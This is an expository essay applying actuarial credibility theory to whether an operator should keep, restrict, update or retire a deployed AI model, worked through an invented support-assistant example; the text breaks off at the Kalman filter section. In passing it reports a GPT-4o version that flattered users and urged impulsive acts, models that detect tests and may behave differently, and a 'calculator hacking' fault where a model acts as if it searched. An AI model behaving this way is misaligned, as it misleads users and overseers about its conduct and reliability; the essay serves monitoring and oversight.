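# Credibility theory and the decision to trust, update or retire a deployed AI model

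## The decision and the evidence

Credibility theory is the branch of actuarial science that deals with how much weight to give an insured's own claims record and how much to give the records of similar insureds. Insurers have worked on this problem for more than a century. A bus company that has one bad year may be dangerous or just unlucky, and the insurer has to set next year's premium before it can know which.

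The operator of an AI model, meaning the organisation that runs it and is responsible for it, faces a similar problem. A model passes its tests and goes into use, answering customers or flagging sick patients. After some weeks its record looks worse than expected. The operator has to judge whether this is due to bad luck, a fault that was there all along, or some change since release, and then act, usually on less data than it would like.

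### What the operator can do

The operator has four options. It can keep the model in service unchanged, perhaps under closer watch. It can restrict the model, for instance by having a person check certain answers or by sending it fewer users. It can update the model, correcting the fault by changing the model itself or the instructions and settings around it. Or it can retire the model, withdrawing it from some or all uses instead of correcting it. Engineers call it a rollback when the previous version takes the retired model's place.

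In April 2025, OpenAI kept, updated and then retired a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, within a few days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the new version on a Friday. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and urged them towards impulsive acts. After watching early use over the weekend, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives along with each conversation) on Sunday night. On Monday it began moving all traffic back to the older version.

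Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* that most methods for coping with changing data consider only whether to retrain, although operators also raise an alert and wait, or go back to the old version. Their scheme treats each of these as a separate action with its own trigger and cost. In their trials on 13 streams of data, policies that retrained freely did best where the cost of retraining was low. At higher costs, the scheme beat all three of the alternatives (retraining at every alarm, retraining on a schedule and doing nothing) on four of the streams, and there only within a limited range of costs. The best action therefore depends partly on what each one costs. It also depends on how bad the model is, and the operator has two kinds of evidence about that.

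### Tests, earlier systems and the record in use

Before release, the evidence consists of test results and the history of earlier systems. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why the usual tests are a poor guide to how often a model will misbehave in use. The tests cover too few of the things people do with a model. They rely on prompts chosen for their difficulty, so a failure rate on the test has no simple relation to the failure rate among ordinary users. Models can also often detect that they are being tested, and may then behave differently.

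The researchers, who work at OpenAI, have numbers for the last two. They gave transcripts to a separate instance of the model GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of standard tests as tests, against about 5% of real conversations. This shows that tests are easy to spot, but not how much a model changes its behaviour when it spots one. The researchers also looked at kinds of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one release to the next, and checked whether results on a set of deliberately difficult prompts had predicted the direction of the change. They had in 54% of cases, barely better than chance.

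Their alternative is to take real conversations with the previous model, have the new model write the next reply, and count the faults. On the same cases this got the direction right 92% of the time, but its estimate of the rate could still be far off. In one fault, which they call calculator hacking, the model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had done a search. For GPT-5.4 they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and later found 35.2, so an operator who relied on the forecast would have underestimated the rate by a factor of about 21. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which may be fixable.

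An earlier model's record is surprisingly strong evidence about its successor. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the naive assumption that every fault would be exactly as common as in the previous model. The simulation came closer for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its overall score was no better. It did better where rates had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, coming closer in 8 of 11 cases. A predecessor's record is therefore a good guide unless the new model behaves differently, and an operator who sees a disappointing record has some reason to suspect that it does.

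A model's record in use is at least about the right system in the right setting, but it starts out small, and averages from small records vary a lot by chance. *Credibility and Bonus-Malus*, a chapter of an actuarial textbook, gives the example of a small employer buying dental insurance for its young male staff. In three successive years it had 8, 12 and 10 of them, and their average dental costs were $500, $400 and $900. A rate drawn from a much larger body of data is $700. The $900 figure doesn't show that the men's teeth have got worse, since with ten people a few expensive treatments could account for the whole rise. The insurer should still give the three years of data some weight.

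A large record can also lack evidence about the behaviour that matters. Before the GPT-4o release, OpenAI had tried the new version on a small share of real users, who seemed to like it, and its standard tests had looked good too. But it had no release test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and the company released it anyway.

Having both kinds of evidence doesn't guarantee a warning either. In early March 2026 Anthropic began to look into complaints that Claude Code, its programming assistant, had got worse. The complaints had real causes, which the company explains in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. But at first it could hardly tell them from normal variation in user feedback, and neither its tests nor its staff's own use of the product reproduced the problems. An operator who combined the two sources at that point would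 have found that each weakly favoured doing nothing.

### Prior, posterior, exposure and exchangeability

In statistics, the prior is what one expects of a system before seeing its own record in use, based on tests and earlier systems. The posterior is what one expects after seeing that record. Actuaries usually calculate the posterior as a weighted average of the prior and the record, giving the record more weight as it grows.

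The amount of evidence is measured by exposure, which is the amount of use behind a record. Car insurers measure exposure in car-years. *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, another textbook chapter, explains that one car insured for a year and two cars insured for six months each both count as one car-year. For a chatbot, the natural unit is a reviewed conversation. Unreviewed conversations add nothing to the exposure, because nobody knows how many of them went wrong.

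Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, uses about 116 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless taxis in four American metropolitan areas. More than 90% of those miles come from three of the areas, and within each area the miles are spread thinly over successive software versions and calendar quarters. An insurer estimating the accident rate of one version in one city therefore has far less exposure to work with than the full 116 million miles.

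Whether one can pool all those miles depends on exchangeability. Cases are exchangeable when their order or labels carry no information, so each can inform the others equally. Jang objects that the standard credibility model treats miles on Phoenix and Miami streets as exchangeable, although the pedestrians, junctions and weather differ.

Operators can make this assumption in two places. An operator who bases its prior on earlier systems assumes that the new one is exchangeable with them, because before seeing its record the operator has no reason to expect it to be better or worse than the others. An operator who adds up all the errors since release assumes that the cases within the record are exchangeable too, so their order carries no information. The basic credibility model makes this second assumption by treating a policyholder's risk as constant from year to year. That is roughly true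 for human drivers, but Jang argues that for driverless cars every software release is a break in the risk, and that the Waymo system of mid-2024 is a different risk from the one of mid-2023.

### Three kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time in a model's inputs, in the right answers to them, or in the model's own behaviour. Any of these changes can mean that the observations within a record are no longer exchangeable.

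The COVID-19 pandemic caused drift in the inputs to the Epic Sepsis Model, a program many American hospitals use to warn staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each hospital system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The share of patients setting off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and the patients who remained were sicker on average. Total alerts rose by 43% even though there were 35% fewer patients, and the University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained of too many. The study did not measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may well have been correct, even though there were more than the nurses could use.

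The right answers can change while the inputs look the same. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained to predict COVID-19 deaths on data from before vaccination. Once most people had the vaccine, the model would dangerously overestimate the risk. *Model Monitoring* (Brauer, Menzel and Wüthrich, 2025), a paper on insurance pricing, calls this kind of change "real concept drift" and a change in inputs alone "virtual drift". The distinction depends on which inputs the model uses. The spread of the vaccine is at least partly a change in inputs if they include vaccination status. Otherwise, patients with the same inputs as before now have a better chance of surviving.

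The Claude Code complaints arose from drift in the system's own behaviour, since neither the programmers' requests nor the standard for correct code had changed. Anthropic traced the complaints to three of its own changes. On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning the assistant does before answering. From 26 March a bug kept deleting the assistant's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for more than an hour, which made it forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April the company added an instruction to keep answers short, and a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one test. Anthropic could look up what it had changed, but a business that rents a model from a supplier may never hear of such a change.

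An operator who mistakes one kind of drift for another can choose the wrong fix, since retraining on new data does not repair a bug in the surrounding software. An upstream fault that corrupts a model's input data can also be mistaken for drift, because it raises the model's errors in the same way. Sadeghian and colleagues warn that retraining at that point fits the model to the corrupted data.

### Revising a belief and updating a model

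Updating a belief, in the Bayesian sense, is different from updating a model, in the engineering sense, though the shared word makes them easy to confuse. When an insurer raises its estimate of a bus company's risk, the buses run as before. Similarly, an operator who reads a few hundred conversations and comes to think less of its assistant has revised a belief, but the next customer still gets the same assistant.

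After an update, customers get a different assistant, so the record collected so far describes, at least in part, a system no longer in service. The update may well reduce errors but leave the operator knowing less about its model than before.

Brauer and colleagues make a related distinction between monitoring, which checks one model on old and new data, and comparison, which checks two models on the same data. Monitoring can show that a model has got worse, but a comparison is needed to tell whether a replacement would be better, which it may not be. They add that completely refitting an insurer's pricing model can change the prices of individual policies considerably, sometimes because of statistical noise, which is one reason insurers often refit on a fixed schedule of a year or two. On such a schedule, some refits are unnecessary and others come late.

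### An invented example

This example and its figures are invented. A company runs an AI assistant that answers customers' support questions, and it has deployed other versions before. The mean error rate across those earlier deployments was 2%. Their underlying error rates typically differed from that mean by about 0.5 percentage points (the standard deviation between deployments).

The new assistant passed its tests and has been in use for some weeks. Reviewers have read 400 of its conversations in chronological order and found errors in 16 of them, six among the first 300 and ten among the last 100.

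The company doesn't know why. It may be chance. Customers may have begun to ask about a new product, or the refund policy may have changed without anyone telling the assistant. Perhaps the assistant itself has changed, or a stricter reviewer took over for the last batch.

Specialists from four traditions would approach this differently. An actuary would combine the assistant's own record with the experience of the earlier deployments, giving the record more weight as more conversations were reviewed. A statistician who tests for change would first ask whether the last 100 conversations came from the same process as the first 300, because an average over two processes may describe neither. A specialist in continual learning, which keeps training a model on new data while trying to preserve what it has learned, would focus on correcting the assistant. A reliability assessor who uses conservative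 Bayesian inference would commit to only a few beliefs about the assistant that the company can defend, then report the worst conclusion allowed by any prior consistent with those beliefs.

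## Actuarial credibility and how it weighs a record

For the new assistant, the actuary's weighted average is

estimate = Z × record + (1 − Z) × prior

The credibility weight, Z, is a number between 0 and 1 that determines where the estimate falls between the prior of 2% and the record of 4% (16 errors in 400 conversations). At Z = 0 the company relies only on what it knew before release, and at Z = 1 only on what it has seen since. Actuaries have two main ways of choosing Z, which give quite different answers here.

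### Origins

Credibility theory grew out of workers' compensation, the insurance that pays employees who are injured at work. Mowbray (1914), in *How Extensive a Payroll Exposure Is Necessary to Give a Dependable Pure Premium?*, calculated how many workers an insurer had to observe before it could depend on its own figures. He considered a figure dependable if it very probably lay within a chosen distance of the truth, and he tried a probability of 90% and a distance of 10%. For temporary disability, which he assumed affected about 5.5% of workers, the insurer needed 4,605 workers. For fatal accidents, at 6 in every 10,000, it needed 448,264. But deaths made up only about a sixth of the total cost, so he could tolerate a 60% error in their share, which reduced the requirement to 12,452. The operator of an AI model also needs more observations to measure rarer failures, but may not want to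 tolerate a 60% error for the rarest and worst of them.

Most employers never have that many workers. Whitney (1918), in *The Theory of Experience Rating*, took the case of a machine shop, which should pay the average rate for machine shops unless its own accidents suggest a different one. He argued that the shop's own record should get more weight if the shop is large, and less if machine shops are all much alike or if the class rate rests on plenty of data. After several pages of algebra and a few approximations he arrived at the weight

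z = Pn / (Pn + K)

Here P is the accident rate of the class and n is the number of workers, so Pn is the number of accidents expected at the class rate. K is a constant that Whitney left to the insurers' judgement.

Insurers used formulas of this kind for decades without a full proof. In *Credibility Procedures*, Bailey (1950) admitted that actuaries still chose all the values by judgement and that trained statisticians thought the procedure absurd. The actuaries' only defence, he conceded, was that it worked. Statistics textbooks of the time treated anything known before the data were collected as worthless. Bailey wrote that only actuaries were in "organized revolt" against this, and he set out to show that they were right.

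Bühlmann (1967), in *Experience Rating and Credibility*, gave credibility theory a general basis. Actuaries had traditionally looked for one proper rate for a homogeneous group of risks, and Bühlmann wanted a method that did not need such groups. In 1970 he and Erwin Straub extended the theory to records of unequal size.

### Limited-fluctuation credibility

Mowbray's approach became limited-fluctuation credibility. *Credibility Methods Applied to Life, Health, and Pensions* (Atkinson, 2019), a guide for the Society of Actuaries, describes it as the most widely used method because it can be relatively simple to apply. The actuary first calculates how many claims an insurer needs before it can rely on its own record alone. The usual standard requires a 90% chance that the observed number of claims will be within 5% of the expected number.

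For the assistant, errors take the place of claims. Suppose that errors are rare and independent of one another, and call the expected number N. The count then roughly follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so its standard deviation is √N. For large N this is close to a normal distribution, which has 90% of its probability within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean. The record just meets the standard when 1.645 standard deviations equal 5% of N:

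1.645 × √N = 0.05 × N

√N = 1.645 / 0.05 = 32.9

N ≈ 1,082

American tax rules require 1,082 deaths before a pension plan can give full weight to its own record when adjusting the official mortality table to its members. A plan with 100 to 1,081 deaths gives its record partial weight, and one with fewer than 100 must use the table unchanged. When each case can fail only once, Atkinson multiplies 1,082 by one minus the failure rate. At a 2% error rate, full weight would require 1,061 errors, and reviewers would have to read about 53,000 conversations to find them.

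For smaller records the method uses a square-root rule. If the outcome of a single case has variance s², the average of n cases has variance s²/n, and its contribution to the estimate has variance Z² × s²/n. The actuary allows this to be as large as it would be for a record that just meets the full standard, n₀, which is s²/n₀. Setting the two equal gives

Z = √(n / n₀)

The number of errors grows in proportion to the number of conversations, so the formula can use errors instead of cases. With 16 errors, Z = √(16 / 1,082), or about 0.12, and the estimate is 2.2%.

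That 0.12 depends heavily on the choice of 90% and 5%. A Canadian guideline for life insurers uses 3% instead of 5%, which requires 3,007 claims and would lower the assistant's Z to 0.07. The agency that runs Medicare has proposed 95% and 10%, which requires 384 claims for a simple count and would raise Z to 0.20. The rule also doesn't account for how good the prior is, so the 2% gets a weight of 0.88 whether the earlier deployments were nearly identical or had little in common.

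Atkinson describes an example from a 2008 practice note of the American Academy of Actuaries. A group of 5,000 policies has produced 1.6 claims per thousand, against a rate of 4.0 per thousand set by the regulator. The insurer uses limited fluctuation to justify cutting the premium by 5%, while the regulator uses a Bayesian method to argue for a 33% cut. The insurer's cut is small because the square-root rule gives little weight to a record with only eight claims. The rule would give no weight at all to a million policies without a claim, because the weight is proportional to the square root of the number of claims. An AI assistant with no recorded failures would likewise get no credit for its record, however long it was.

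### Bühlmann's estimator

Bühlmann looked for the weight that makes the estimate most accurate on average. He assumed that every insured has its own underlying risk, which nobody can observe directly. In the dental insurance example, *Credibility and Bonus-Malus* suggests that this risk might reflect the local water quality and the number of dentists nearby. For a support assistant, it might reflect how confusing the company's products are or how well its help pages are written. The assistant's underlying error rate is p, and the average rate over all such deployments is m, which is 2%.

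The weight depends on two variances. The variance between systems, a, measures how much underlying error rates differ between deployments. These rates have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, so a is 0.005², or 0.000025. The variance within systems, v, measures how much luck affects a single conversation. An outcome that is 1 (an error) with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p), and v is the average of this over all deployments, 0.02 × 0.98 − 0.000025 = 0.019575.

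Bühlmann considered only estimates that are a straight-line function of the record, c + b × record, and looked for the c and b with the smallest expected squared error. For the estimate to be right on average, c has to equal (1 − b) × m. That already makes it a weighted average, with b as the weight on the record. The error is then

p − estimate = (1 − b) × (p − m) − b × (record − p)

The term with (p − m) is there because this assistant may not be typical, and it grows if one trusts the prior too much. The term with (record − p) is luck in the sample, and it grows if one trusts the record too much. The two are uncorrelated, so for a record of n conversations the expected squared error is

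(1 − b)² × a + b² × v/n

Differentiating with respect to b and setting the result to zero gives (1 − b) × a = b × v/n. Solving for b, and calling it Z from here on:

Z = n / (n + K), where K = v / a

K is the Bühlmann constant, the exposure at which the record and the prior get equal weight. For the assistant it is 0.019575 / 0.000025 = 783 conversations. The reviewers have read 400, so Z = 400 / (400 + 783), or about 0.34. The estimate is then 0.34 × 4% + 0.66 × 2%, or about 2.7%.

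Whitney came close to this in 1918. His formula originally included the standard deviation between risks in the same class, and that version gives a K of 784 with the assistant's numbers. He replaced the whole expression with a constant because he thought it was impossible in practice to measure that deviation for every class.

The expected squared error also shows how much the weighting improves the estimate. The table gives its square root, a typical error in percentage points, for four ways of estimating the rate from 400 conversations. The expectation is over deployments like the company's earlier ones, with each weight fixed in advance.

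| Method | Weight on the record | Estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior alone | 0 | 2.0% | 0.50 |
| Square-root rule | 0.12 | 2.2% | 0.45 |
| Bühlmann | 0.34 | 2.7% | 0.41 |
| Record alone | 1 | 4.0% | 0.70 |

Estimating the rate from the 400 conversations alone, without the operator's history, gives the largest error on average. Ignoring the conversations and assuming 2% does better. Bühlmann's weight does better still, although its typical error of 0.41 percentage points is large for a rate of two or three per cent.

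In the dental example too, Bühlmann's method gives the employer's record more weight than the square-root rule does. The textbook assumes that average costs in comparable groups range from $400 to $800, which makes a group's own record informative. Bühlmann's method then gives the employer's 30 observations a weight of 0.92, for an estimate of $602, while the square-root rule gives them a weight of 0.49, for an estimate of $647.

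### Unequal exposure and the estimation of K

Bühlmann's original model gives every period of a record the same weight. This seldom suits a commercial policyholder, whose fleet may change size from year to year. Bühlmann and Straub weight each year by its exposure and use total exposure in place of n. *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* sets an exercise in which a fleet has 5 claims in its first year with 9 vehicles, 4 in its second with 12, and 4 in its third with 15. The total is 13 claims in 36 vehicle-years, or 0.36 per vehicle-year. The average for all policyholders is 0.5, and the exercise's assumptions make K equal to 10 vehicle-years. Z is therefore 36/46, or 0.78, and the estimate is 0.39 claims per vehicle-year. The insurer should expect about seven claims from the 18 vehicles in the fourth year.

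The assistant's record also came in two batches of unequal size. It made six errors in the first 300 conversations, a rate of 2%, and ten in the next 100, a rate of 10%. A plain average of the two rates would be 6%, but weighting each rate by its exposure, the number of conversations, gives the correct 4%.

But it also discards the order of the conversations, because the statistical model treats them as exchangeable. The estimate would still be 2.7% if the ten errors had come first, or if all 16 had been spread evenly. Later versions of credibility theory give recent data more weight. As early as 1914, Mowbray wrote that if a new body of experience differed from an old one by more than chance should allow, conditions had probably changed, and the insurer should look for other evidence of the change.

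An actuary can estimate K from a portfolio, meaning the records of a number of comparable systems. The variance within systems is the average of the variances inside each record. For error rates this is especially easy, because the rate itself determines the variance of a single outcome. The variance between systems is harder, since nobody observes the underlying rates. Observed rates differ more than underlying ones do, because each contains some luck, and the actuary has to subtract the part that is due to luck:

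variance between systems = variance of the observed rates − (variance within systems) / n

Suppose reviewers had read 1,000 conversations from each of the company's earlier deployments. Even if every deployment had the same underlying rate, the observed rates would have a standard deviation of 0.44 percentage points because of sampling. If the true rates had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, that of the observed rates would be about 0.67. A company that forgot to subtract the sampling variance would get a K of about 440 instead of 783 and a Z of 0.48 instead of 0.34, so it would overreact to each new record.

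The subtraction sometimes gives a negative number. In another of the textbook's exercises, one policyholder has 3, 0 and 0 claims in three years and a second has 3, 0 and 3. The variance within each record is 3, the variance of the two averages is 0.5, and the estimated variance between policyholders is −0.5. A variance can't be negative, so the result means that the records are too noisy to measure the difference between the policyholders, though there may still be one. A company with two or three earlier deployments and short records for each could easily get the same result, and would then have to choose K by judgement, as Whitney's insurers did.

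### Where linear credibility and full Bayes agree

Bühlmann's estimator uses only the mean and variance of the underlying rates. A full Bayesian analysis needs the whole shape of their distribution. For probabilities the usual choice is a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α / (α + β). It is convenient because seeing x errors in n conversations turns it into another Beta distribution, with parameters α + x and β + n − x. The new mean is

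(α + x) / (α + β + n)

A Beta distribution with a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 0.5 points has α = 15.66 and β = 767.34, which sum to K = 783. The new mean is (15.66 + 16) / (783 + 400), or 2.68%, the same as Bühlmann's formula gives before rounding. The result is the same as if the company had already reviewed 783 conversations, found 15.66 errors in them, and then added the new 400.

Bailey proved this equivalence in 1950. In *A Bayesian View of Credibility* (1964), Mayerson noted that actuaries had until recently developed their procedures separately from statisticians' methods. Jewell, in *The Credible Distribution*, credits Bailey and Mayerson with showing that the credibility formulas are exactly Bayesian for certain distributions. He also credits Bühlmann with showing that for all other distributions the formulas are the best straight-line approximation to the Bayesian result.

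Bailey also pointed out that someone who claims to know nothing still has a prior. If every error rate from 0% to 100% were equally likely beforehand, the estimate after 16 errors in 400 conversations would be 17/402, or 4.2%. This is higher than the observed rate of 4% because the prior's mean is 50%.

### Where they differ

Bühlmann's estimate and the one from Bayes' theorem differ when the underlying rates don't follow a convenient curve. Suppose the earlier deployments were of two kinds: 96% were sound, with an error rate of about 1.9%, and 4% had a serious fault and a rate of about 4.4%. The mean is still 2% and the standard deviation still 0.5 points, so Bühlmann's estimate is still 2.7%, although neither kind of deployment has that rate. Bayes' theorem gives an estimate of 3.4% and a 58% probability that the new assistant is one of the faulty ones. That probability is much more useful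 than Bühlmann's estimate to a company deciding whether to keep the assistant.

Atkinson also mentions that a full Bayesian estimate, unlike a credibility estimate, need not lie between the record and the prior. With these two kinds of deployment, a record of exactly 2% would lower the estimate to 1.9%, because such a record would be strong evidence that the assistant was sound.

A straight-line formula can also mislead when losses are very uneven. Bailey calculated what to conclude from a single loss when most losses are small and a few are enormous, as in accident insurance. After a loss fifty times the average, his straight-line formula raises the insured's estimated cost to about 2.4 times the average. The full Bayesian answer is only about 1.3 times, since one huge loss is mostly bad luck. Bailey used this result to defend insurers' practice of giving more weight to frequent small losses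 than to a rare large one of the same total, which had baffled statisticians. The same problem arises for an operator who adds up the money each error cost instead of just counting errors.

### The case for credibility

Actuaries can defend the linear formula even where full Bayes would be more accurate, because the company may not know enough to do full Bayes properly. The company would need many earlier deployments to tell whether error rates form one smooth hump or split into a large group of sound deployments and a small group of faulty ones. It would need fewer to estimate the mean and two variances that the linear formula uses. If the company guesses the shape wrong, the Bayesian answer will look more precise than it is.

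The weight is also easy to audit. A regulator or a customer can redo the calculation by hand using only the number of errors, the number of conversations, the prior mean and the two variances, and can dispute each of these separately. Some actuaries set K by judgement, which the textbook describes as a way of balancing responsiveness against stability. The weight is still easy to audit in that case, because everyone can see which K the actuary chose.

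Credibility weighting prevents overreaction to small records, whether bad or clean. If reviewers had found one error in the first ten conversations, the raw rate would have been 10%, but the estimate would have risen only from 2% to 2.1%. Ten clean conversations give a raw rate of zero, which nobody should believe. Bailey wrote that estimates of this kind, which take whatever rate best fits the data, "would be suicidal" for an insurer, because the most common record has no losses and would lead to a premium of zero. The record gets more weight as it grows. After 4,000 conversations with errors in 4% of them, Z, the weight on the record, would be 0.84 and the estimate nearly 3.7%.

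This caution also means that a bad system takes longer to detect. If the assistant's errors continued at 4%, the estimate would not reach 3% until reviewers had read 783 conversations, nearly twice as many as they have now. Bühlmann's formula minimises the average error over a whole population of deployments, which requires biased estimates for the unusual ones. An insurer can tolerate that bias because overcharging some customers offsets undercharging others. A company with a single assistant in service has no other deployments to offset an error, though it may still regard the formula as its best option before it knows which kind of assistant it has.

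### Quantity and quality

A common complaint about Z is that it measures the amount of evidence and not its quality. Atkinson quotes another actuary, Don Behan, who warned colleagues that outsiders hear "low credibility" as an accusation that the data are wrong, when it only means that the data get less than full statistical weight. The opposite mistake, taking high credibility to mean that the data are right, is more dangerous for an operator. If the reviewers had overlooked half of the assistant's errors, the record would still have a Z of 0.34. If all ten errors in the last batch came from one outdated help page, the 400 conversations would contain less independent evidence than the formula assumes, but Z would still be 0.34.

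The formula does respond to one aspect of data quality, the amount of noise. Atkinson works through a life insurer's record of 273 deaths among policies worth between $50,000 and $500,000. By the square-root rule, with a standard that allows for the variation in policy size, the record gets a weight of 0.51 for estimating the death rate but only 0.38 for estimating the rate of dollars paid out. Using 0.51 for the dollar estimate would overstate how much the insurer knew.

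In the remaining cases, the complaint is correct, and actuaries deal with it outside the formula. Whitney said that his theory covered only independent accidents, not catastrophes, and insurers removed the excess cost of catastrophic losses from the record before applying it. *Limited-Fluctuation Credibility under Uncertain Priors* (Baron, Ye and Chattopadhyay, 2021) quotes the American profession's current standard, under which actuaries should consider whether either body of experience has segments that don't represent the whole. Someone therefore has to judge the quality of the record before weighing it, and a precise-looking Z doesn't show that anyone has done so.

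### When the prior is uncertain too

The square-root rule treats the prior as if it were known perfectly, so the actuary can put nearly all the weight on it however poor the record is. The rule therefore always gives an answer. Baron and colleagues drop this assumption. In the simplest of their three versions, the record's and the prior's contributions to the estimate must each have a high probability of staying within a set distance of the truth. Noise in the record therefore limits how large Z, the weight on the record, can be, and uncertainty in the prior limits how small it can be.

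If the ceiling is 1 or higher, the record can have full credibility. If the ceiling is below 1 but above the floor, the record has partial credibility, and any weight between the floor and the ceiling meets the standard. If the floor is above the ceiling, there is no credibility, which means that no mixture of the record and the prior meets the standard. This differs from Z = 0, which would mean relying on the prior alone.

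All three outcomes occur in their scenarios, which give an insured three years of data and set the distance at 5%. With 600 claims a year of fairly uniform size, the record earned full credibility. Cutting the claims to 360 a year reduced this to partial credibility, as did making their sizes much more variable. With both changes together, no weight was acceptable. With a more precise prior, whose standard deviation was 3,000 instead of 10,000 on a mean of 72,000, the record could again be given a weight of between 0.62 and 0.74, depending on the version of the standard. A gap between the prior mean and the insured's true mean can also rule out every weight, as it did in one case they plot when the gap was two standard deviations or more.

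By their 5% standard, the invented company would have no credible estimate. A typical deployment would produce eight errors in 400 conversations, which limits Z to at most about 0.07. To lower the floor on Z to that level, the company would have to know the average error rate of such deployments to within a standard error of about 0.055 percentage points. Since deployments differ by 0.5 points, it would need more than 80 of them. But 5% of a 2% error rate is a tenth of a percentage point, which is much more precise than the company needs to make a decision. If it accepts errors of half a point instead, ten earlier deployments are enough to allow any weight up to about 0.36, a range that narrowly includes Bühlmann's 0.34.

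## Credibility when the risk changes over time

Bühlmann's formula assumes a fixed underlying error rate, so it gives old and new conversations equal weight even if the rate has changed since release. Actuaries began to relax this assumption in the 1970s, and two recent papers apply the idea to American insurers and to driverless taxis.

### Evolutionary credibility

Jones and Gerber (1975), in *Credibility Formulas of the Updating Type*, studied premiums that an insurer revises once a period:

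new premium = (1 − Zₙ) × old premium + Zₙ × claims in period n

Zₙ is the weight on the latest period alone, whereas Z in Bühlmann's formula is the weight on the whole record. The old premium already reflects the earlier periods, so the insurer doesn't need to keep their figures. Jones and Gerber proved that the best linear estimate takes this form if expected claims are the same in every period and the covariance between two periods' claims depends only on the earlier period.

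A risk that follows a random walk meets both conditions. In each period it moves up or down by a random amount, which averages zero and has nothing to do with earlier moves. The calculation uses three variances: W, the variance between systems at the start; V, the noise in one period's record; and δ, the variance of one period's movement. The weights are then

Z₁ = W / (W + V)

Zₙ = (δ + V × Zₙ₋₁) / (δ + V × Zₙ₋₁ + V)

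The product V × Zₙ₋₁ is the uncertainty about the risk (as a variance) that remained after the previous period's data. The risk has moved since then, which adds δ. The weight on the new data is the total uncertainty divided by the total uncertainty plus the noise.

If δ is zero, the uncertainty shrinks every period, and so does the weight on each new period. All periods end up with equal weight, and the result is the same as Bühlmann's. If δ is positive, the uncertainty never goes away and Zₙ settles at some level Z between 0 and 1. Data m periods old then have weight Z × (1 − Z)^m, which decreases geometrically with age.

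Suppose reviewers read 100 of the assistant's conversations a week, and the six early errors came at a rate of two a week. W is the variance between deployments, 0.000025. V is the variance within systems divided by 100, or 0.00019575. Suppose also that the underlying error rate typically drifts by 0.25 percentage points a week, which makes δ equal to 0.0025², or 0.00000625.

| Week | Errors in 100 | Weight on the week, fixed risk | Estimate, fixed risk | Weight on the week, drifting risk | Estimate, drifting risk |
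|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.113 | 2.0% | 0.113 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.102 | 2.0% | 0.127 | 2.0% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.092 | 2.0% | 0.137 | 2.0% |
| 4 | 10 | 0.085 | 2.7% | 0.144 | 3.2% |

If the risk is fixed, the four weekly revisions give the same 2.7% as applying Bühlmann's formula to all 400 conversations at once. With drift, the estimate is 3.2%, because the bad week is also the latest. If the bad week had come first, it would be 2.6%. Drift also raises the total weight on the record from 0.34 to 0.43, because the prior describes the assistant at release and also goes out of date.

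Drift limits how much the company can learn. If the rate is fixed, reading 400 conversations reduces the typical error of the estimate from 0.50 percentage points to 0.41. With drift, the typical error after four weeks is 0.53 points, slightly worse than before the review began, because the rate changes about as fast as the reviewers can track it. At 100 conversations a week, the error would settle at 0.57 points, however long the reviews continued. At 400 a week, it would fall to 0.38. Under drift, the error therefore depends on how many conversations the reviewers read each week, and hardly at all on the total they have read since release.

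The estimate depends on the figure of 0.25 points a week, which was a guess. If the rate typically moved by 0.5 points a week, the estimate after the fourth week would be 4.2%, higher than the raw record. Four weeks of data from one assistant can't show which figure is right. The company would have to estimate the drift from the longer records of its earlier deployments, or choose it by judgement.

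A random walk is also a slightly odd model of an error rate, because the rate has no tendency to return to normal. The 2024 paper *An Observation-Driven State-Space Model for Claims Size Modeling* instead uses a risk that varies while its average stays the same. Each forecast is a weighted average of the estimate from the record and the prior mean. Suppose the assistant's error rate tends to move a tenth of the way back to 2% each week, while random movements keep the spread between deployments at 0.5 percentage points. The weight on the whole record then levels off at about 0.44, whereas with a fixed risk it would approach 1 as the record grew. A company that believes its assistants drift and recover should therefore never rely entirely on the record, even after years of use.

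Ahn, Jeong and Lu (2021), in *On the ordering of credibility factors*, warn that some models of a drifting risk give certain periods a negative weight, so an extra claim in such a period would lower the premium. They also think that recent claims should count for more than old ones, and that an actuary has to check whether a given model ensures this.

Insurers have a reason to discount old claims even when the risk doesn't drift. Jones and Gerber show that if Z stays constant, future premiums eventually repay every period's claims in full, which keeps the insurer's cumulative gain or loss within bounds. With a fixed premium, the variance of that gain or loss after 100 periods is 100 times the variance of a single period's claims. With Z at 0.2, it levels off at about 2.8 times. The operator of an AI model gets no such repayment, because an overcautious estimate next month doesn't compensate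 the customers who got wrong answers this month.

The random walk also assumes that the error rate changes in many small steps. If the assistant's error rate jumped from 2% to 10% in the fourth week, the drifting formula would need five weeks at the new rate to reach an estimate of 6%, and the fixed formula would need eleven. Abrupt changes therefore require methods designed to detect them.

### The Kalman filter

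Engineers already had a more general form of this recursion, the Kalman filter, which they use to track moving objects, such as aircraft, from noisy measurements. The filter first predicts where the object should be by now, adding some uncertainty because the object has moved. It then corrects the prediction by a fraction of the gap between the prediction and the new measurement.

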